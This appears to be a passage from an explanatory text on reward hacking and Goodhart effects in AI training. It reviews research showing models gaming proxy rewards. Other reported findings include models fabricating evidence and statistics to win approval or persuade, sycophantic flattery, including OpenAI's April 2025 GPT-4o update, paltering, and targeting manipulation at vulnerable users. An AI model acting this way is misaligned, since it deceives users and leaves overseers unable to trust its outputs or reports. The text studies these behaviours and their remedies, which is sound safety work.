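Using the identity requires knowing the rewards of true and false outputs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses, without that knowledge, what happens when the score omits something people care about. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but a constraint stops all of them from being high at once. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

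The paper's main example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first as revenue and engagement increase, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains. In the paper's simulation, this happens whichever two of the four attributes the system optimises.

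The theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. First, for every level of value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, pushing the proxy to its limit drives total value below any given level, whatever algorithm is used. The first condition arises naturally from diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, and that ratio eventually approaches zero.

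An invented example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose an answer's charm c and accuracy t draw on the same limited effort, so that c² + t² can't exceed 100. The answer's value is c + t, but its score is c alone. An answer with a charm of 2 and an accuracy of 9.8 has a value of 11.8. Raising its charm to 7.1 lowers its accuracy to 7.1 but increases its value to 14.1. Raising its charm to 10 reduces its accuracy to 0 and its value to 10, which is lower than at the start. But if an editor rejects every answer with an accuracy below 7, charm can't go much above 7.1, and the value stays at 14.1.

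The theorem assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones. That is plausible when an answer needs caveats that take up space and make it less appealing, but less plausible when the true answer is also the easiest to write. Raters give some weight to truth, so the model fits their ratings best if the omitted attribute is the part of accuracy they can't check.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. For truth, it also seems close to circular, because holding accuracy fixed requires a way to measure it.

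The other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees an improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies does better. If each new proxy trades off only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best possible state, provided value and the constraint have suitably regular shapes.

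### The rise and fall of true reward

Language models show the same pattern of gains followed by losses. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people about every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

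The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, these curves fit the gold score R well:

- Best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The curve for best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the result is no better than with no optimisation. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

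Gao and colleagues interpret the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. The mildest kind, *regressional* Goodhart, arises when the score is quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better in quality. Selecting higher-scoring answers in this case improves quality less than the scores suggest, but it never lowers quality on average.

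The decline therefore needs another explanation, and the researchers mainly suspect *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation takes the outputs outside the range where the proxy worked. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher even when they are absurdly long. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the system actively manipulates the measure. The researchers thought their models were too weak for that, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

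Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. A KL penalty behaved like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though this may depend on the training settings. Under some simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model k times during optimisation should add b × d × log k to the gold score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy.

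The gold score, however, is itself the output of a reward model, not a measure of truth. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what raters approve and what they actually want. If the proxy matched the gold model perfectly, the decline in these curves would disappear, but the resulting system would still tell raters any falsehood that the gold model scored highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation even in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these algorithms too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

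In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) work out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Beyond about log M, further divergence adds no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The relationship closely matched experiments in which a model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, collecting more data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%.

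### Rare errors with enormous scores

A penalty on KL divergence is meant to keep a model close to outputs that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases.

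Suppose one output in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and scores a million points. Training that raises this output's frequency to 1% adds about 10,000 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.08. If the output were a million times rarer and its score a million times larger, raising its frequency to 0.1% would add a billion points with a divergence of only 0.02. The other outputs are as true or false as before, so the model is no more truthful than the base model despite its higher reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy of this kind can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

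"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores of ordinary generated text were approximately normal, which suggests light tails, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. But these were only two models, both small by current standards, and the errors in other sources of reward may be distributed differently. The paper's theorem also doesn't show that training will find policies that score very highly without being more useful, only that the KL penalty won't rule them out, whereas a reward with a fixed maximum does.

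With light-tailed errors that are *independent* of quality, the news is much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. Truth is a yes-or-no matter, but the covariance identity gives a similar result for it. Suppose the reward is a bonus of b points for true outputs plus a random error with the same distribution for true and false ones. Then m₁ is exp(β × b) times m₀, so the odds that an output is true are multiplied by exp(β × b), and more pressure always helps. (This needs the average weight to be finite, which heavy tails prevent.)

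In the four-output example, the average reward of true outputs was 0.42 points higher than that of false ones. If the errors in the reward had been independent of truth, this difference would have raised the share of true outputs from 60% to 84% at β = 3. Instead, the share fell to 5.9%, because the outputs whose reward most exceeded their merit were all tailored falsehoods. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice too. This seems very likely for ratings, since a writer who isn't bound by the facts has more ways to please the reader.

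### More capable systems can find better ways to score

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether greater capability makes a bad proxy more harmful. They trained systems on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They made the systems more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and in some cases by training them for longer or giving them finer control or better information. More capable systems often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them.

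In one traffic simulation, the system controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to shorten the average journey, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road so that it never merged. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed went up, but the people in the stopped car were stuck. The behaviour of the smaller networks would have given a developer little warning of this.

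The proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated in this case, but in most of the others, systems exploited a proxy that correlated well with the true reward, as in the four-output example. The correlation fell during training, though it generally stayed high.

The covariance formula suggests that capability can make the difference because multiplying by a weight can't produce an output that the base model has no chance of writing. Consider a weaker model that can't tailor falsehoods but otherwise produces the example's outputs in the same proportions. Optimisation to β = 3 would raise the share of its outputs that are true from 67% to 99.4%, with an average reward of 1.79. At the same β, only 5.9% of the more capable model's outputs are true, but its average reward is 2.93, so a developer who can see only the reward would consider the upgrade a success.

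Capability doesn't always have this effect. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Atari system for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks steered better and also scored more points in the game, which was the true aim. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They tried only two sizes, though, and both models may already have been able to write whatever fooled the reward model. More capability is dangerous when it lets a model produce a new, high-scoring falsehood, but it is safe or helpful when the best new option is true.

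### When optimisation makes answers truer

Strong optimisation pressure favours truth when the highest-scoring output the model can produce is true. If the polished truth in the example scored 3 and the tailored falsehood 2, the share of true outputs would rise from 60% to 95% at β = 3 and approach 100% as the pressure increased further. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N sampling moved answers towards correcting the user on questions where the reward model favoured correction, which agrees with this at least in direction.

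A developer who can check truth can also add a bonus for it, but how large the bonus must be depends on the optimisation pressure. In the original example, a bonus of 0.5 points is just enough to keep 60% of outputs true at β = 1. At β = 3, the same bonus leaves only 22% true, and keeping the share at 60% takes about 1.06 points. Under extreme pressure, the bonus has to offset the tailored falsehood's full 1-point lead over the polished truth. A tailored falsehood that fools the checker would receive the bonus too and keep its lead.

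## What happens when the objective is people's approval?

In RLHF, the checker is a reward model that imitates a human rater. The reward is therefore two steps removed from the facts, since it depends on the rater's verdict and on the model's imitation of that verdict. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: what the developer wants, such as a correct answer; the verdict of a human rater, who usually has little time; and the automatic score that replaces the rater during training.

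A false answer can be rewarded because of mistakes by the human raters or by the reward model trained on their ratings. Raters take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and earlier studies found that they approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns the same weaknesses from their ratings, and it may also lack information that the raters had.

Wen and colleagues measured some of this loss for computer programs. When two people judged the same program, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63. The automatic score used in training had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, so it predicted one person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did. Correctness was also correlated with the verdicts, but less strongly, at 0.49.

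The step at which the truth is lost affects whether a developer will notice. If a model exploits a weakness that only the reward model has, a developer who reads a few outputs will probably see the problem. For instance, researchers once trained a system to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure, and the summaries were barely readable. But if people share the reward model's weakness, the developer may be fooled too.

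### Training models to look correct

To test whether this happens, Wen and colleagues needed tasks on which they knew the right answers but people in a hurry didn't. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers cut the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

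They trained models with 7 billion parameters and used three training scores. Two came from reward models for the stories. One imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other was a general model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for the programs. But evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS.

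The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results. The readers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 questions.

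| Task and training score | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The column for wrong outputs covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

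Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people didn't drive the averages either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF.

### What the models learned to do

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the original version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. It also sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for one answer, gave plausible statistics and quotations, and made subtle mistakes about cause and effect that were hard to notice. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because figures the model had made up seemed to support it.

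The programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found it harder to spot mistakes by reading the code and had to rely on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

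Wen and colleagues also tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, could detect the RLHF model's wrong programs. It did little better than guessing, although probes had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its programs. One plausible reason is that the RLHF model didn't internally represent that its programs were wrong. Its training had rewarded it for passing two simple tests, which it could do without representing whether the rest of the program worked.

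For comparison, the researchers trained models on correctness itself. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the increase in approved wrong outputs was much smaller than before. The story model gave more correct answers, but its arguments for them were no better, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This is the paper's best evidence that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led the models to mislead.

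### A dispute about the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the story experiment had given the model little chance to be right. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored arguments without the passage, using only the question, the two choices and the argument itself. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

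They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both it and the language model the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but went back to shortened passages and a reward model that couldn't see the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

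Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters don't have time to read long sources either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions it. They have a good case that the experiment doesn't show what RLHF does by default, because a company training a model to answer questions about documents would let it read them.

However, the repeat doesn't show how far people would be misled, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study and tested only one of the three settings. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the score rises, so the version with shortened passages didn't qualify, even though its score rose and its answers remained close to guesses. An evaluator with three minutes might still have found those answers increasingly convincing.

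The programming result has less serious flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The reward also came from two simple tests rather than human ratings, so the result shows what happens when a score very closely imitates one habit of raters. None of the models was large, and evaluators with more time or skill might have caught more errors. The experiments support a conditional claim: when neither the model nor its judge can establish the facts, training for approval makes the model more persuasive without changing its accuracy.

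### How a rater's bias becomes the reward's bias

The raters in the story experiment lacked time, but even a rater who knows the facts may prefer a false answer because it agrees with the user. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance identity describes how optimisation acts on a given reward, also explain how such a preference gets into the reward.

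Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. In the standard *Bradley–Terry* model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference in reward between A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If they choose A 60% of the time, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

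Suppose a user writes that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising, but adds that they aren't sure. Some possible replies agree and others correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing reply with each correction and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. If the preferences fit only roughly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

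Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten agreeing replies are warm and plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so silly that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so the average reward is lower for agreement.

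The low average comes entirely from the silly replies, which optimisation soon removes. By the exponential formula, agreement becomes less common only while the pressure β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, a model that used to agree half the time will agree 57% of the time.

Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue doesn't remove a reward model's bias towards agreeing with the user. If raters prefer replies that match the user's politics, whether left-wing or right-wing, the model can learn to reward agreement even though the data as a whole favour neither side.

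Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour agreement. The rater may like a reply that sounds supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They didn't test this, but if they're right, it is a problem for any company that trains on its own users' ratings.

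### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the bias in three public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions that either included a user's wrong guess or were followed by a correct answer and a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average rewards of the two sets.

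The three reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when they offered a guess. The rate was similar for all three, so the larger models were no better. When the researchers chose the best of N replies on these prompts, the share of sycophantic replies rose as N grew. A public 8-billion-parameter model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

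By the same figures, correcting the user earned the higher reward on 60–70% of the prompts. This fits the large improvement in GPT-4's TruthfulQA score after RLHF, and it is a serious objection to any claim that approval and truth generally conflict. Raters who know that muscle can't turn into fat tend to prefer the reply that says so. RLHF can therefore improve accuracy on average while reducing it on a large minority of questions.

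Both percentages are rough. The researchers told the language model to be supportive in one set of replies and strictly factual in the other, so tone may partly explain the reward models' scores. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models trained on private data, and results for three small public models may not apply to those.

### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, a developer could subtract something from the score whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues ask how small the penalty can be if it only has to stop RLHF from making the model more sycophantic than it was. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights, exp(β × reward), of agreeing and correcting replies. The answer is

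penalty = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the muscle example, m₁/m₀ is 1.35 at β = 1, so the penalty is 0.30 points and the share of agreeing replies returns to 50%. Of all the policies that don't increase this share, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two corrections or any two agreeing replies. It therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings.

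The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that was there before RLHF. A separate coefficient for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper derives a version with a single penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. The paper doesn't test it in training, but it cites 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then produced fewer sycophantic replies.

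To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether each reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Detecting agreement is hard because a reply can endorse a belief simply by mentioning some things and not others, and optimisation will tend to push the model towards replies that the detector misses. Knowing whether the user is wrong is harder still. The developer can look this up for questions with known answers, but for the rest, a penalty on agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right.

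### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the update, published on 29 April, OpenAI described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable and said it had restored an earlier version. It explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

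The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came three days later and contains more detail. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

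OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the older signals score a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, while users' ratings score the agreeing reply 2 points above the correction. The agreeing reply wins once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, even though none of the scores have changed.

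OpenAI's usual pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Results looked good on tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

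The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the model's replies, which is much the same as what the new signal had trained the model to achieve. A trial like this can show that training has failed to please people, but not that the model now pleases them too much.

Late on Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first account it had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when a falsehood later disappoints the user, but people can stay satisfied with false beliefs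 for years.

The episode is realistic but untidy evidence about what happens when approval is the objective. It involved a leading product and the company's ordinary way of updating it, rather than a laboratory set-up with the documents missing. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF with hired raters has been shown to mislead people, but they accept that training on users' own feedback has done so in practice.

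### Claims that stop depending on beliefs

A sycophantic model might be confused, or it might have accurate beliefs and not report them. Liang and colleagues designed their "Bullshit Index" to separate the two. For each of a set of statements, they estimate how probable the model thinks it is, using the probability the model gives to an answer when they put the matter as a multiple-choice question. They also record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true. The index is

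index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives four phones a 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% chance of supporting 5G. For each phone, it either claims that the phone supports 5G or denies it.

| Phones it says support 5G | Correlation | Index |
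|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 90%, 70% and 30% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% and 10% | −0.95 | 0.05 |

The last row shows Frankfurt's liar, who pays close attention to the truth in order to say the opposite. The index measures indifference to the truth rather than dishonesty. Its formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so the liar gets the same low score as the honest assistant in the first row.

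Liang and colleagues used a simulated marketplace to compare small Llama models before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The researchers controlled the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The table gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8b described that product as having the feature.

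| What the assistant has been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so before training about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were supported by what it knew. Afterwards only 39% were, slightly more than the 33% it would have reached by saying yes to everyone. Its knowledge still restrained it a little. Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the assistant knew nothing and by about 16 when it knew the claim was false.

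The index rose by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's beliefs hadn't deteriorated as much as its claims, and it had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. Users were happier, and over 80% of replies received the top rating. However, the index is undefined for an assistant that always says yes, and this training was pushing the model in that direction.

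Some of the new habits involve no false statements. *Paltering* means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. In the marketplace, it became 57.8% more frequent after RLHF. It also became the most harmful of the four habits studied, and each instance did almost twice as much damage to the quality of people's purchases as before.

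The marketplace is close to a worst case. People rated the assistant before they could find out whether the product had the feature, so a false promise didn't lower its rating. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same four habits increased by only about 8–10%. Those figures also depend on an AI judge. Human judges of the same material agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time.

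Liang and colleagues found that asking several larger models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reason before answering led to more paltering and more empty rhetoric. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

### Users who are easier to please

A model that can tell users apart could mislead only those who won't notice, much as the mattress assistant made its false claim only to customers with sore backs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this by training models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

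The users in that study were simulated, and real people may be harder to read. But the incentive doesn't depend on how many users are vulnerable, because each conversation is rewarded separately. If a falsehood raises approval among 2% of users, and the model can recognise them, it gains reward by telling the falsehood only to them, without losing any from the others.

Such a model would also be hard to catch with the methods that failed in April 2025. Suppose manipulation raises approval among the 2% from 50% of their conversations to 100%. Average approval across all users would then rise by one percentage point. Expert testers, who are unlikely to be among the 2%, would see a well-behaved model, and a trial with ordinary users would show slightly higher approval.

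## What happens when the objective is to change people's beliefs or choices?

A reply can change someone's mind without pleasing them. A juror, for example, may dislike a prosecutor's speech and still vote to convict. When developers reward a system for persuasion, its score depends on what listeners believe or do afterwards, whatever they thought of the conversation.

The objective of changing people's beliefs or choices doesn't penalise truth, since true claims can be very convincing. Whether an AI pursuing it tells the truth depends on whether true claims convince better than the alternatives, and whether listeners can tell the difference. Researchers have tested this with simulated listeners, which are practical to train against, and with tens of thousands of people. Falsehoods became more common in both settings, but the results differ on whether the falsehoods were what persuaded the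 listeners.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

To count the facts a model invents, researchers need to know exactly which facts it was given. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built games from the records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each game has a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and makes three speeches to another, which plays a juror. After each speech, the juror replies and gives its probability of convicting. Any evidence the prosecutor cites that the list doesn't support counts as a fabrication.

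The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. The reward was the change in the juror's probability from start to end, plus a small bonus for keeping to the required format. It did not depend on whether the prosecutors stuck to the evidence. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

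With the stubborn juror, 100 steps of training raised the average shift toward conviction from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left this juror about 96% sure of convicting. During the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

An AI auditor also checked each game for 42 persuasive strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Some distort the facts, such as fabricating evidence or misrepresenting evidence that is on the list. Others are coercive, such as pressing the juror to update its belief. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Prosecutors trained against the neutral juror fabricated evidence in 73% of games, and those trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all games.

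Fabrication also spread to two settings in which the models had not been trained: a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

### Some honest strategies worked too

These results don't show whether dishonesty was the only way to win. To find out, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. In some, the prosecutor had ordinary instructions. In others, the researchers told it to use just one of the 42 strategies or gave it definitions of them all. They measured how strongly the use of each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief.

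Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some prompts or models are more persuasive overall, so a simple correlation between strategy use and the juror's belief would be misleading. The researchers therefore subtracted the effects of the case and the set-up from both measures and correlated what was left. For example, if jurors typically end at 80% in a strong case, a speech that takes them to 85% counts as slightly better than expected, while a speech that takes them to 60% in a case where they typically end at 30% counts as much better.

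Misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication had some of the largest positive correlations. Appeals to logic also had large positive correlations, as did anchoring, which means giving the listener a starting point that influences later judgements. A prosecutor could therefore have raised its score honestly. The reward was the same for honest and dishonest gains of equal size, so training could favour whichever effective behaviours were easiest to find. The correlations don't prove that any strategy caused the shift, since a strategy may be common in speeches that are convincing for other reasons.

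### Failing to recognise one's own inventions

A prosecutor that cites an imaginary witness may know that the witness isn't in the evidence, or it may have lost track of the evidence. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training, then asked the models from each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Sometimes they asked directly, and sometimes they first replayed the game up to just before the fabrication.

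Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones, which suggests they were more blatant. But models that had trained longer accepted more of any given set of fabrications as true. All the models did worse when asked in the prosecutor's role. The sample contained only fabricated claims, so the results don't show whether the models became worse at telling true claims from false ones or readier to call any claim true.

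In either case, honesty offers less protection than one might hope, since a model that accepts its own inventions can state them honestly.

### Instructions, penalties and better detection

The simplest remedy was to tell the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Wei and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the models on 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. This reduced the number by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and on whether the games were its own or came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

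The improvement faded once the researchers began rewarding the models for shifting beliefs, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In some games, the prosecutor identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech.

Changing the reward was more effective. The researchers deducted 0.3 points for each misaligned strategy the auditor found, so three would cancel the maximum reward for shifting the stubborn juror. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. In models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, it fell by 72% and 61%.

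The penalty reduced the gains in persuasiveness. The belief shift grew by 27% and 26% with the penalty alone, compared with 76% and 132% in the original training. Adding the clean examples raised these gains to 31% and 49%. This combination gave the best overall results, with a balance between persuasion and misconduct similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it applied once per strategy, so a prosecutor that invented six pieces of evidence lost no more than one that invented a single piece. The auditor's job was unusually easy because it could check every claim against a complete list of the evidence. A company selling mattresses or a party seeking votes has no such list for everything its system might say.

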